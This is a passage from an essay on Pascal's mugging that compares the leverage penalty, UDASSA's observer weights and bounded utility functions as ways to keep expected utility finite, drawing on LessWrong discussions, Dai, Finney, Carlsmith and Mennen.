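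Yudkowsky added that the argument applies not only to people but to causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects, as long as the network is finite. A randomly chosen node has at most about a 100/3^^^3 chance of being in a unique position to affect 3^^^3 others. He had no answer for infinite networks and suspected that the problem might be infinity itself.

The leverage penalty lowers the probability that a vast number of lives depend on you, but not the probability that those people exist. A hypothesis in which 3^^^^3 people exist and nothing you do affects them is not penalized. The penalty also does not depend on how much computation physics requires, so it does not favor theories in which the distant universe is only a painted backdrop.

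One commenter called the idea an "intelligent kludge", a patch over two theories that do not work together. That seems too strong, because the counting argument would be just as good if nobody had ever thought of Pascal's mugger. But the argument assumes that, before looking at any evidence, you should regard yourself as a random pick from everyone who exists. That assumption is open to dispute, and one way to defend it is to count the bits needed to locate an observer within a world.

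### Why the leverage penalty needs the complexity penalty

*Pascal's Muggle* also shows that the leverage penalty is too weak when it replaces the complexity penalty. If you give a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 to the stranger's offer to save 3^^^3 people for five dollars, you expect to save one life, which is a very good bargain. You could then haggle him down to saving 3^^^3/500 people for a penny. The probability rises to 500/3^^^3, so you still expect to save one life, and you would pay the penny.

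The problem is even worse when we sum over all possible offers. If the probability of saving 3^^^3 lives is 1/3^^^3, the probability of saving 3^^^3 + 1 lives is 1/(3^^^3 + 1), and so on, each offer adds one expected life and the total is infinite. These also can't be the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses, because they add up to more than 1.

Using both penalties keeps the expected number of lives at stake bounded. A hypothesis with description length K that puts N people's lives in your hands gets a prior of about 2^-K × 1/N. Multiplying that prior by the N lives at stake gives about 2^-K. Since the 2^-K terms add up to at most 1, the expected number of lives at stake over all hypotheses is at most 1, or at most 100 with the slack in the definition of control.

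| Prior for a threat to N people | Expected victims from that threat | Sum over all threats |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-K (complexity penalty) | N × 2^-K | diverges |
| 1/N (leverage penalty) | 1 | diverges |
| 2^-K / N (both) | 2^-K | at most 1 |
| 2^-K / t, with t at least N (computing cost) | at most 2^-K | at most 1 |

If the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, the combined penalty leaves about 10^-299 expected deaths, even with the factor of 100. If a life is worth a million times as much as five dollars, you would need at least a millionth of an expected death to justify paying. Raising the threat from 3^^^^3 people to 4^^^^4 makes almost no difference, because only the few bits that describe the number change. If the stranger backs up his claim, say by opening a hole in the sky, the expected deaths rise with the strength of that evidence, but the number he names still hardly matters.

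A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* noticed a connection between the two bottom rows of the table. If you divide a program's weight of 2^-l equally among the t steps of its run, each step gets 2^-l/t, which is the expression in the speed prior. But this division leaves the world's total weight unchanged, whereas the speed prior makes a vast world itself improbable. Under the leverage penalty, the vast world may well exist, but you are unlikely to be at the one point in it that controls the rest.

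### Ten to the eightieth centuries of life

A penalty on influence might seem to rule out too much. People who work to prevent human extinction often argue that the whole future, which could be very large, depends on what we do now. Yudkowsky checked whether we could still believe this under the leverage penalty.

The galaxies within our reach contain about 10^80 atoms. He supposes, very loosely, that our descendants could turn them into the equivalent of 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, none of them for much more than a century. If those 10^11 people share responsibility for the future, and up to 10 decisions settle each future life, the prior probability of being in their position is about

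10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^-68

A prior of 10^-68 is very small, but about 226 bits of evidence can overcome it, since 2^226 is about 10^68. Yudkowsky argues that looking around a room is enough. Taken at face value, only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on early Earth. Experiences that only those creatures have favor the hypothesis that you are one of them by a factor of about 10^69. Combined with the prior, that gives odds of about ten to one in favor.

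He points out that the eyes send the brain about a megabit of data per second, so 226 bits arrive almost at once. A commenter fairly objected that he moved too easily from bits of data to bits of evidence. Data is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if it would be much less likely under the others, so the calculation depends on how rarely anyone else in the universe has experiences like ours.

Simulations could make such experiences less rare. Yudkowsky considers whether later civilizations might simulate their ancestors, so that the experience of looking around this room happens 10^20 times in simulations for every time it happens in the original world. The chance that you are in the original would then be about 10^-20. Multiplying this by 10^80 centuries of life still gives an expected 10^60 centuries. The leverage penalty does not require belief in such simulations, and it can stay the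 same whether or not they exist.

It takes little more to believe that you are influential even among humans. Suppose that only 10,000 people in history make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies. Being one of them is 10 million times rarer than being human, which adds only about 23 bits to the 226 bits. Anyone who rejects the belief as too improbable should, by the same standard, doubt that they live on Earth. So for stakes of this size, the penalty leaves the probability roughly where ordinary evidence puts it. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, however, the experiences of a human lifetime could not be nearly rare enough to make up for the low prior, unless the people at stake are certain to have very different experiences from yours.

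### Bystanders, paperclips and one very long life

Hanson commented that the 2013 essay had not misstated his suggestion, although he did not think he had considered it very much at the time. He agreed that a leverage factor "seems to deal with the basic problem", but expected people to propose more scenarios that would undermine the solution, and other readers of the essay proposed several.

One commenter asked about bystanders who overhear the stranger's offer. He hasn't asked them for five dollars, so they have no leverage. If the penalty applies only to you, they could believe him while you must not, even though they hear the same words and see the same stranger. The commenter imagined some bystanders stepping forward to help, and others then pointing out that anyone who joined in would divide the chance of success by 3^^^3.

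Another commenter gave the simplest reply, which is that the stranger is also one person among 3^^^3. The bystanders should find it just as improbable that he in particular controls everyone's fate. They are also in a rare position. If 50 people can overhear each genuine offer, a random person is at most 50 times as likely to overhear one as to receive one, and a factor of 50 is trivial next to 3^^^3.

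In another supporting example from the discussion, Catherine wins a lottery on a planet of 3^^^3 people, and someone claiming to be a lottery official asks for her identity card. One person in 3^^3 spends the day dressing up as a lottery official and stealing cards. There are therefore 3^^^3/3^^3 false officials and one real one, so Catherine should keep her card, and the people near her should advise her to do so. The ratio of false officials to real ones lowers the probability that the official is real, and this ratio is the same for Catherine and the people near her.

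This works because few people can witness any one offer, such as one made by a stranger in an alley. If the whole planet watched a genuine offer on television, the viewers could reasonably believe that somebody had received it. The recipient would still have to consider the many people who hallucinate being on television. The recipient and the viewers may therefore still disagree somewhat, despite having nearly the same evidence.

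A harder case involves Clippy, LessWrong users' name for an agent that cares only about paperclips. The stranger offers it 3^^^^3 paperclips. Hanson's argument works because 3^^^^3 people cannot all control one another, so a random person is probably not the one in control. But Clippy is not a paperclip, so it could never have been one of the things at stake. The commenter who raised the case considered it incidental that the victims in the original story are people, like you, and thought no solution should rely on it. A defender of the penalty admitted he was not sure it covered Clippy.

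Another user replied that Clippy might value 3^^^^3 paperclips only as a fraction of all the paperclips that could exist. That fraction cannot exceed 1, so the offer is worth little unless Clippy already thinks that many paperclips are possible. This protects Clippy by bounding its utility, which would work without any leverage penalty.

Yudkowsky's version with causal nodes covers paperclips in principle, since a paperclip is also part of the causal network. Before looking at any evidence, you would have to consider yourself equally likely to be any node, including part of a paperclip. But you know that you are thinking, and paperclips don't think. If nearly all the nodes are paperclips, that observation is evidence of about 3^^^^3 to 1 that you are one of the exceptions, which cancels the penalty.

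The same difficulty arises with people whose lives are unlike yours. In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that the penalty applies even if the simulated people know they are powerless, because most minds in such a world would still be controlled. A critic of *Pascal's Muggle* described a universe in which someone builds hypercomputers, machines more powerful than any Turing machine, and uses them to run any number of happy lives. Everyone inside sees a floating sign that says they are in a simulation, but you see no sign. If N people have signs, not seeing one is evidence of about N to 1 that you are outside the simulation, which cancels the whole leverage penalty.

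Random errors would normally limit the strength of such evidence, since among 3^^^^3 people some would hallucinate a life without the sign. But a program can simulate people who never hallucinate. Then only the complexity penalty remains, and the stakes can outgrow it as before. Yudkowsky at first defended such a large update as reasonable on these assumptions. The critic answered that almost any action would then have enormous expected value, because the assumptions have some probability of being true. Yudkowsky replied, "That does sound like a problem." He felt that the case ought to violate Hanson's principle somehow, but could not say how.

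This seems to be the most serious objection to the leverage penalty, because the stranger can describe his victims in any way he likes for a few extra bits. A penalty on computing time would still work against signs and paperclips if an ordinary computer has to simulate each one. It would not obviously work against hypercomputers, which might run any number of lives in a single step.

The stranger's claim could also involve very long lives instead of a vast number of people. In an example from the comments on *Pascal's Muggle*, a man on television promises a vast number of years of happiness to those who pay him five dollars, and a vast number of years of pain to those who don't. Yudkowsky replied that this still involves a vast number of centuries of life, and that causal nodes have to produce every moment of them.

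A commenter also asked how this would make a different threat less credible. In this threat, someone has an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship, and has discovered that the universe will last another 3^^^3 years. Unless you pay him five dollars, he will tie you up in the ship for all that time. Only one person is at stake, and it seems quite possible for one person to control the fate of another.

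One answer in the discussion was that you would be very unlikely to find yourself at the beginning of so long a life, when one choice settles all the rest. If you are equally likely to be at any moment of that life, the probability of being at the beginning is around 1/3^^^3.

It is not clear that you could. One commenter doubted that the reasoning applies to moments of a single life, since Yudkowsky in 2013 remembers being Yudkowsky in 2012, but not the other way around. Another replied that to last that long, the ship could have only about a one in 3^^^3 chance of breaking down each year, and no amount of testing could establish such reliability. This is a good reason to doubt the ship, but a weaker reason to doubt a stranger who claims to run our world as a program. A deterministic program does not wear out, and an instruction to run it for 3^^^3 years takes very few bits.

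Counting moments also doesn't account for how bad each moment is. The LessWrong discussion *tactics against antipascal mugging* includes the objection that a rule like Hanson's fails if the stranger threatens to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3^^^3. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* thought it impossible to make one human life 3^^^3 times better without making it longer. That may be true of humans, but the stranger could claim to have built another kind of mind.

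In a more elaborate case that leads to the same point, the stranger runs simulations of human civilization one after another. In each, he asks a few people for five dollars, and in return he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. The commenter who proposed this case supposed that perhaps one in a billion points in such a world has this much influence, so being at one of them is not very improbable.

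However, all the harm that people control has to happen to somebody. If one person in a billion controls a googolplex specks, the average person must be exposed to about a googolplex divided by a billion of them. An ordinary life is too short for that many, so the people in the simulations would have to live immensely long or suffer immensely in a short time. If there is a limit to how much harm can happen to one person, the average harm a person controls cannot exceed it. The leverage penalty therefore depends on such a limit, or on every additional unit of harm needing its own causal nodes, so that a single pain of intensity 3^^^3 would take about as many nodes as 3^^^3 ordinary pains.

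## The case for dividing a world's weight among its observers

The leverage penalty assumes that, before you look at any evidence, you are equally likely to be anyone who exists. In the late 1990s, on everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible worlds exist, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested using description length to set these probabilities too. Under his proposal, each experience has a weight that falls as the experience takes more bits to describe. As a result, 3^^^^3 victims together cannot weigh more than the world they live in.

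### A world program and a locator

The proposal is known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is another name for the universal prior. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* credits Dai with the idea and suggests that the AI researcher Paul Christiano reinvented it in 2011. In between, the computer scientist Hal Finney stated it briefly in *UD + ASSA* (2005), which treats observers as patterns of information and gives each a weight equal to the fraction of all possible programs that print it.

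*Summary of UDASSA* defines an observer-moment as a stretch of experience so short that nothing in it perceptibly changes. The self-selection assumption is that you should think of your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with heavier ones more likely to be drawn.

Finney suspected that most of an observer-moment's weight comes from programs with two parts. One part computes a whole world, and the other, the locator, picks out one observer-moment in it. If w is the world program and s is the locator, the weight is about

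2^-(l(w) + l(s))

Description length measures how long a program is, regardless of how much computation it does, so a program that computes a whole universe to print one experience can still be short. The observable universe has room for about 10^185 cubes one Planck length across, and it has lasted about 10^61 Planck times. These are the smallest units of length and time that current physics can describe. A number that picks out one cube at one time takes about 820 bits. The locator also needs a rule for extracting an experience from the matter there, but a direct record of a brain with tens of billions of neurons would take billions of bits.

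### Why the victims' combined weight has a limit

Take one world program w. The machine computes the world and then reads a locator. It has to know where the locator ends, so no locator can be the beginning of another. The argument about coin tosses that applied to whole programs therefore applies to locators, and their weights add up to at most 1:

Σ 2^-l(s) ≤ 1

Multiplying both sides by 2^-l(w) gives the combined weight of every observer-moment in the world:

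Σ 2^-(l(w) + l(s)) ≤ 2^-l(w)

This limit is the same for one victim, for 3^^^^3 victims and for an infinite number. Christiano valued the result mainly for infinite universes, where weight cannot be divided equally among observers. In such a universe, most observers are so far from any natural starting point that it takes many bits to say where they are, and their weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

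Suppose that harm counts in proportion to weight, and let H be the most harm that can occur in one observer-moment. The expected harm from the stranger's threat is then at most H × 2^-l(w). The expected harm summed over all worlds is at most H, so expected utility converges, as it does with the combined complexity and leverage penalties.

This doesn't yet show that you should keep the five dollars, because your own experiences also have small weights. If your locator takes 820 bits in the ordinary world and the stranger's story adds 1,000 bits to the world program, the victims' combined weight is at most 2^(820 − 1000) = 2^-180 (less than 10^-54) times the weight of your present observer-moment. Even if the worst possible moment were a trillion times as bad as a moment of being five dollars poorer, the threat would not be worth considering. But if your locator took 2,000 bits, the limit would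 be 2^1000, which is far too high to justify refusing.

The subject is still under discussion, and LessWrong's *UDASSA* page lists three posts from between May and August 2026, two of them by David Matolcsi, a mathematician by training. Matolcsi considers a stranger who offers to create 3^^^3 happy people in return for five dollars, which would otherwise buy an ice cream. He reasons that he and everyone else whose choice is closely tied to his hold a non-negligible share of all the weight, so nothing the stranger could do would be 3^^^3 times as good as the ice cream. This seems right, but it still allows for something a googol times as good. Dismissing an offer of that size still depends on the penalty for the thousand bits it takes to describe the stranger's story.

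### How likely you are to be someone, and how much they count

As a theory of self-location, UDASSA only assigns a probability to your being each observer. It does not follow that an observer you are unlikely to be matters less. Someone could accept all the weights, give the stranger's world a probability of 2^-l(w), and still count each of its 3^^^^3 deaths as fully as any other death. The expected harm would then be as large as before. The limit on harm requires the ethical assumption that a being counts in proportion to its weight.

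Dai has described two ways to interpret this weight. It might measure how much an observer-moment exists, in which case an experience with less weight would involve less suffering in some literal sense. Or it might only measure how much you care about the observer-moment. Dai wrote in 2011 that he was still going back and forth between them.

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* proposed such a discount in 2007, and Yudkowsky asked whether the value of his existence was shrinking as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate. The commenter said it was, but that everyone else's value was shrinking by the same factor, so the change would not affect any choice. Yudkowsky doubted that the proposal made moral sense, however convenient it was. The commenter had doubts too, but argued that some discount is unavoidable because the sums do not converge without one. The convergence problem is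 a reason to want a discount, but it does not show that distant or hard-to-describe people matter less.

If we grant the ethical assumption, it handles several cases that were difficult for the leverage penalty. The floating sign that only the simulated people see cancels the leverage penalty, but their combined weight is still at most that of their world. It also handles a single life of 3^^^3 years, because all the moments of that life share the same limited weight. An agent that values paperclips could be built to value their weight instead of their number.

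Pain of unlimited intensity is still a problem, as it was for the leverage penalty. Commenters on *Pascal's Muggle* asked why the value of one observer-moment should have a limit, and a defender of UDASSA agreed that without one, utility is unbounded again.

### A world of 2^20 people

A small example shows how the weights differ from a leverage penalty. In a world program that simulates 2^20 (1,048,576) people, each locator would take 20 bits if serial numbers were the only way to tell people apart. Each person would then get 1/2^20 of the world's weight, as the leverage penalty requires.

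But a locator can also use a rule, such as "the first person" or "the person whom the operator outside spoke to". Suppose a locator starting with 0 continues with a 20-bit serial number, and one starting with 1 continues with a 9-bit code for one of 512 rules. Serial-number locators are then 21 bits long and rule locators are 10 bits long, and each kind gets half the world's weight in total. A person who fits no rule gets a share of 2^-21, while someone who fits one rule gets about 2^-10, or 2,049 times as much.

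If the population grows, the serial numbers get longer but the rules do not:

| Population | Share of an ordinary person | Share of the person who was asked | Leverage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 2^-21 | about 2^-10 | 2^-20 |
| 2^1000 | 2^-1001 | about 2^-10 | 2^-1000 |
| 3^^^^3 | 1/(2 × 3^^^^3) | about 2^-10 | 1/3^^^^3 |

A real rule would have to define "operator", "person" and "spoke to" for a machine, which might take 500 bits instead of 9. The share would then be about 2^-500, but it would still not depend on the population.

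Description length supports the leverage penalty only on average. The shares of N people add up to at most 1, so the average share is at most 1/N and the average locator takes at least log N bits. No more than 1,024 people can have locators of 10 bits or fewer, however many people there are. Almost everyone in a vast world therefore gets a share close to the share the leverage penalty assigns, or less. The exceptions are people with short descriptions, and the only person who receives an offer from outside the world is likely to be one of them.

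A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* objected to Yudkowsky's penalty that short programs can pick out the people who receive genuine offers, so their shares are much larger than 1/3^^^3, and the mugging returns if utility is unbounded and every victim counts fully. The same reasoning changes Catherine's lottery, in which false officials vastly outnumber the real one. All the people who meet false officials have a combined share of at most 1. If the real winner has a share of 2^-500, the odds against her are at most 2^500 to one, and a large enough prize would outweigh those odds.

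If weight determines how much people count, the person who was asked does not cause the same trouble. The calculation then depends on the victims' combined share, which cannot exceed 1 even if the stranger gives every victim a distinctive mark. Deriving the leverage penalty from description length fails if victims are still counted equally.

### Equal shares and reality-fluid

*Pascal's Muggle* contains another model, which divides a world's weight equally among its causal nodes. Yudkowsky asked what reality would have to be like for the combined complexity and leverage penalties to be correct. He answered that every possible world exists and has an amount of "magical reality fluid" equal to 2^-K. In a world of 3^^^3 nodes, each node gets 1/3^^^3 of that world's fluid. He chose the silly name so that he would not mistake it for an explanation of something that confused him.

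Equal shares give no special treatment to the person who was asked, so they produce a true leverage penalty, but they only work for finite worlds. With infinitely many nodes, equal shares add up to infinity unless each share is zero, in which case the total is zero. One commenter suspected that the two models give the same results to within a constant factor, but the example of the person who was asked makes this doubtful for individuals.

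If people count in proportion to their fluid, equal division also makes the value of a world an average over its nodes, which has strange ethical consequences. Two worlds with programs of equal length are equally bad if the same fraction of their nodes belongs to people in pain, even if one world contains a single sufferer and the other contains 3^^^^3. Adding a lot of empty space would make either world better, because the empty nodes would take fluid away from the sufferers. Someone who refuses to pay the stranger on these grounds is using a form of average utilitarianism, the view that average rather than total well-being matters, which many philosophers reject for other reasons.

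### Copies and the number of possible minds

Finney wrote that "copies count". Two exact copies of a person need separate locators of about the same length, so together they weigh about twice as much as one. Nick Bostrom made a related argument in 2006, that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. He also argued that unreliable or partly parallel hardware could produce a fractional number of experiences.

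Christiano illustrated the difficulty of counting copies with a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of you. Someone slices it into two computers, each one atom thick, and both keep running the simulation. If the slicing doubles the amount of experience, it is hard to say when this happens, especially if the layers could already run independently. Christiano preferred to say that the thick computer counted double all along. A locator can point to either layer, so the number of short descriptions is the same before and after the cut.

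Dai found this counterintuitive. He asked whether someone living on the thick computer would be indifferent between moving to a thin one and letting a coin toss decide whether the simulation ends. Another commenter thought the result depended on the kind of locator, because one that found the computer at an early time and then followed it would hardly change in length if the computer lost a layer of atoms. The disagreement matters less for the mugging than it may seem, because it concerns how their world's weight is divided among the victims, not how much weight there is.

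People who do not use weights can still appeal to the number of possible minds. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that a human brain has about 10^10 neurons and that the number of possible brain states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If each neuron is either on or off, there are 2^(10^10) states, a number with about three billion digits, which is far smaller than even 3^^4. Most of the stranger's 3^^^^3 people must therefore be exact duplicates, and the commenter was not sure that duplicates mattered much.

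Ignoring duplicates limits the harm, but the limit is much too high to help. If everything that happens to a person in a lifetime fits in 10^40 bits, a generous allowance, then there are at most 2^(10^40) distinct human lives. A short program can run through all of them once each, so a threat against one copy of every possible person would be simple to describe and would put up to 2^(10^40) lives at stake. A penalty of 1,000 bits makes no noticeable difference to a number that large.

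The stranger might also say that his victims are not human. The commenter's answer was that there are few small programs, so a population of 3^^^3 distinct minds must include some that are incomprehensibly large, and specifying a huge mind that we have reason to care about may take a long description. Another commenter objected that humanity might one day grow, step by step, into a mind of size 4^^^^4, which could then list all the interesting things of size 3^^^3. A program for this needs to specify our universe, plus a few more bits that give its inhabitants access to an enormous computer. If we would endorse each step of that growth, as the second commenter claimed, a short program can specify enormous minds that matter to us.

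### Finney's worry about branching worlds

In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) raised a difficulty he credited to Dai. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into branches at every quantum event, and every outcome occurs in some branch. A locator then has to specify the branch as well as the place and time. If each event has two equally likely outcomes, n events add n bits to the locator. Finney concluded that an observer's weight in such a universe is practically zero.

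He found none of the ways out very attractive. One possibility is that most branches somehow contain the same people. Another is that the universe does not branch, and a short program with a short seed generates events that only look random. In that case, most of our weight would come from worlds in which everything, including which sperm reached which egg, had been fixed since before the Big Bang.

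Finney's conclusion is true of one exact observer-moment, but it seems less worrying for all the branches together. After n events there are 2^n branches, each with a share of 2^-n, so their shares still add up to 1. A person in a random-looking branch should not be surprised to be there, even though any particular branch was very improbable. Matolcsi makes a similar point by letting a simple program describe a probability distribution over experiences instead of requiring it to pick out one experience directly.

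The worry affects the calculation about the five dollars because I assumed a locator of 820 bits, and specifying a quantum branch could add far more than that.

If you compare the victims only with your own exact observer-moment, the limit is too high to be useful. People in other branches who face the same choice also lose five dollars if they pay, so the comparison has to include them too. It therefore matters that Matolcsi counts everyone whose choice is closely tied to his.

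### Room numbers and golden obelisks

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined UDASSA at length in 2021. He thought it might help with infinite populations, but found its treatment of finite ones hard to accept. Suppose identical people are in numbered rooms, and the shortest locator for each person is the room number in binary. On the machine Carlsmith uses as an illustration, each extra digit divides the weight by three. The number 2 is written 10 in binary, one digit longer than the number 1, so under UDASSA someone who knows only that she is in one of these two rooms should be 75% confident that she is in Room 1.

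Now suppose that the same person wakes once in each room, with no memory of the other waking. Each time, someone offers her a bet that pays $30 if she is in Room 1 and costs $70 if she is in Room 2. The bet has an expected value of $5 by her own probabilities, so she accepts it both times and always loses $40 in total.

Carlsmith thought that treating the weights as degrees of concern was no better. The number 100 has seven binary digits, so a person in Room 1 would count 729 times as much as an identical person in Room 100. Giving the first person a lollipop might then matter more than saving the second person's arm. An advocate can reply that real locators are not room numbers, and that the differences in weight between ordinary people may be small. But some inequality is unavoidable in an infinite population, because equal nonzero shares cannot add up to a finite total.

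Carlsmith also doubted that anyone can work out what the theory implies. The shortest program for an experience might mix the world and the locator together. Even if they are separate, we don't know which locators are shortest. In one of his examples, ten identical people occupy rooms numbered with the first ten primes from left to right, while the hats in the rooms get larger from right to left. Nobody knows whether the shortest locators use the primes, the hats or something else, and the answer also depends on the choice of universal machine. He also wondered why he was not a quark, since a quark should be easier to specify than an observer. Finney had noticed that his own rule seemed to allow for being a table or the number 3, and he restricted attention to patterns similar to ourselves.

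These are serious objections to using UDASSA to predict who you are, but they matter less for the limit on the victims' combined weight, because the proof holds whichever locators are short.

Matolcsi's main worry is that people could change their own weights. If a civilization built the largest golden obelisk in the universe, "the planet with the largest golden obelisk" would become a short locator for it, and everything that happened there would count for more. Other civilizations would then have a reason to build larger ones. Yudkowsky asked a similar question in 2007 about a giant arrow in orbit that pointed at him. The commenter replied that the arrow would also raise the value of everyone near him, but that doesn't help with a race between distant civilizations.

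In another of Matolcsi's examples, people write out the program for a better world and cover galaxies with copies of the text. A short program can then find the text and run it, so the better world gains weight even though nobody built it. The stranger could presumably do the same for a world full of victims. He still could not push their weight past the overall limit, but it is hard to believe that writing down a description of suffering makes the suffering matter more.

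### Dai's ten-sided die

Dai had given up the view by 2007, and he reposted part of his reasoning in 2019 in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*. In its thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will never let you out. He rolls a fair ten-sided die and asks you whether it landed on 0. If you answer correctly, he will support your family. If the die landed on 0, he makes 90 copies of you before you answer, who will all give the same answer as you.

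Dai treats the die's ten results as ten equally weighted universes. The universe where the die shows 0 contains 91 copies of you and the other nine contain one each, for a total of 100 observer-moments. The self-selection assumption therefore gives a probability of 0.91 that the die landed on 0. Yet Dai would answer that it did not, because that answer gets his family support in nine universes instead of one. He decides by the weight of the outcomes he cares about, not the weight of his own observer-moments.

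One commenter replied that 0.91 could still be the right probability, if you remember that the scientist pays once per universe, not once per copy. Another thought the universal prior would give 0.1, because specifying one of the copies takes extra bits. Either reply might save the self-selection assumption, but neither makes this decision depend on it.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objected that the universal distribution gives no weight to uncomputable structures. Computation is only a small part of mathematics, and he saw no way to be sure that structures outside it do not exist. He worried that an AI built on this distribution could never come to believe in an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever it observed. He tried basing weights on descriptions in set theory instead, but then had to ask which set theory to use and whether it covered everything that could exist. He concluded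 that no objective weighting was needed. The weights could express how much a person cares about different outcomes, and could differ between people.

This removes the need to explain what reality-fluid is, but it also removes the reason for using description length. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* observed that any distribution would stop the mugger if you have one unit of care to divide among all creatures. Matolcsi came to a similar view in 2026. If the weights are only preferences, he can decline to count obelisks, but he could also rank worlds by drama and give half his concern to the most dramatic one. He found that ranking about as compelling as ranking by simplicity.

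Whatever weights a person chooses, if the shares within a world add up to at most 1 and no single moment can be worse than H, then no world can be worse than H. Dividing concern this way therefore amounts to adopting a bounded utility function over worlds, with the limit set by the worst possible moment in a single life.

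## The case for bounding utility or ignoring tiny probabilities

UDASSA limits how bad a world can be by dividing concern among its observers. A bounded utility function sets the same kind of limit directly, without requiring a theory of observers or changing the prior. Another option leaves both the prior and the utility function unchanged and modifies only the decision rule, treating probabilities below some threshold as zero.

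### Why leave the prior alone

Both repairs respect the view, raised earlier against the speed prior, that probabilities should match the world whatever choices they lead to.

Suppose instead that a prior lowered the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the utility at stake in it. Someone who cares about distant people would have to assign a far lower probability to a stranger's threat against 3^^^^3 people than someone who cares only about himself would. The two could have the same evidence and make no mistakes, yet still bet against each other on whether the stranger has any powers. Their probabilities would differ only because they want different things, and what they want is not evidence about the stranger.

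The leverage penalty avoids this objection because it comes from counting how many people can control how many others. But in 2017 Alex Mennen argued on LessWrong that the penalty fails for other reasons, and that it isn't really why people refuse to pay.

Suppose the stranger gives you impressive evidence of his powers and adds that if he controls 3^^^3 lives, a certain outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. At long enough odds, you might bet on the horse. But if you assigned his story a probability anywhere near 1/3^^^3, the tip would be worthless at any odds a bookmaker could offer. Mennen used a case like this to argue that people do not assign such tiny probabilities. He seems right about what people believe, though a defender of the penalty could answer that they ought to ignore the tip.

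Mennen's other argument is about which policy you would choose in advance. Imagine that 3^^^3 copies of you exist. A being from outside the Matrix approaches exactly one of them, asks for five dollars, and kills all the others if that copy refuses. No other copy ever experiences anything similar. If every copy follows the same policy, a policy of refusing kills almost 3^^^3 people. The policy has this effect whichever copy you are, so the leverage penalty has no unlikely coincidence to penalize.

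Critics pointed to a much more probable world, also with 3^^^3 copies, in which ordinary liars make the same threat to perhaps one copy in 10^10. A policy of paying would cost each threatened copy five dollars, and the total loss should outweigh the deaths in the less probable world. In a follow-up, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen answered with a world of (3^^^3)^2 copies, in which 3^^^3 receive genuine threats, each against 3^^^3 others. The critics can then propose an equally large world full of liars, and he can propose a larger one with genuine threats. He compared the exchange to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... comes to 0 or 1.

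Some readers of Mennen's first post had concluded that they should pay. Mennen thought this was a mistake, and that he had encouraged it by considering only a few salient outcomes. If utility grows in proportion to population, the sums over all outcomes do not converge, so they cannot be used to decide whether to pay.

### Whether a hundred times as many lives are a hundred times as good

Mennen argued mainly against the assumption that utility is linear in the number of lives, which makes n planets like ours worth n times as much as one. He offered a choice between two options. In the first, humanity is certain to grow into a civilization of 10^100 people with long and happy lives. In the second, there is a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance that humanity goes extinct now. The second option has ten times the expected number of lives, but he thought almost everyone would refuse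 it. Neither the probabilities nor the ratio of the populations is extreme, so the usual reasons for refusing the mugger don't apply.

One commenter said he would tentatively take the gamble, and suspected that other people were intuitively comparing the exponents, 100 and 102. Mennen accepted that people often neglect scale, but replied that a very strong preference is hard to dismiss as a bias when the case against it is weak.

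He also explained what it means to have an unbounded utility function. If you prefer A to B, then for any probability above zero, there is some outcome C so good that you would take B instead of A in return for that probability of C. This nearly describes someone who pays the mugger. Mennen concluded that anyone who would refuse at every possible stake has a bounded utility function, even if they say otherwise. This follows only if the probability stays above some fixed level as the stake rises, because someone whose credence falls fast enough can refuse every offer and still have an unbounded utility function.

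The foundations of expected-utility theory give some independent support for a bound. Leonard Savage derived the theory from rules about rational preference that always produce a bounded utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's earlier derivation allows an unbounded one, but it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. A reasoner who spreads probability over infinitely many programs faces gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

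### A utility function with a ceiling

A simple bounded function is

U(N) = N / (N + c)

where N is the number of lives at stake and c is a constant that we choose. While N is much smaller than c, U is about N/c, so 2,000 lives matter twice as much as 1,000. When N equals c, U is one half, and it never reaches 1 however large N becomes. The first life counts for about 1/c, so no number of lives can matter more than about c times as much as the first.

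With this function the sum over all hypotheses converges:

Σ 2^-K × U(N) ≤ Σ 2^-K ≤ 1

The function also limits the expected loss from refusing any threat. If the stranger's story has a prior of p, that loss is at most the equivalent of p × c lives. A story of 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10^-301, so with c = 10^20 the expected loss is at most 10^-281 of a life, whether he names a googol victims or 3^^^^3. If a life is worth a million times as much as five dollars, you should refuse this threat as long as c is below about 10^295.

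Above that level, the bound gives no protection. With c = 10^400, the threat against 3^^^^3 people is worth about 10^99 lives, and you should pay.

A low bound creates a different difficulty, because lives near the ceiling hardly count:

| Lives at stake | U(N) | Value of one more life, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| c/100 | 0.0099 | 98% |
| c | 0.5 | 25% |
| 9c | 0.9 | 1% |
| 99c | 0.99 | 0.01% |
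| 999,999c | 0.999999 | one trillionth |

Let c be 10 billion, and suppose you must choose between the certain deaths of 90 billion people and an 89% chance that 3^^^^3 people die. The first has a disutility of 0.9 and the second an expected disutility of about 0.89, so minimizing expected disutility means choosing the second. It is hard to believe that anyone who cares about the victims would choose this way.

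Whether some value of c avoids both difficulties depends on the probabilities. Someone with this utility function refuses Mennen's gamble on 10^102 lives if c is below 10^101. A value of 10^100 is therefore consistent with both the common reaction to his example and a refusal to pay for a 1,000-bit story. But in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has the powers and will keep his promise. For someone who gives the stranger's threat that probability, c would have to be below 10^10, which is barely more than the number of people now alive. The deaths of a second 8 billion people would then count less than 40% as much as those of the first 8 billion. A bound works much better for someone who already accepts the complexity penalty than for someone who picks a small-sounding probability.

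### Treating small probabilities as zero

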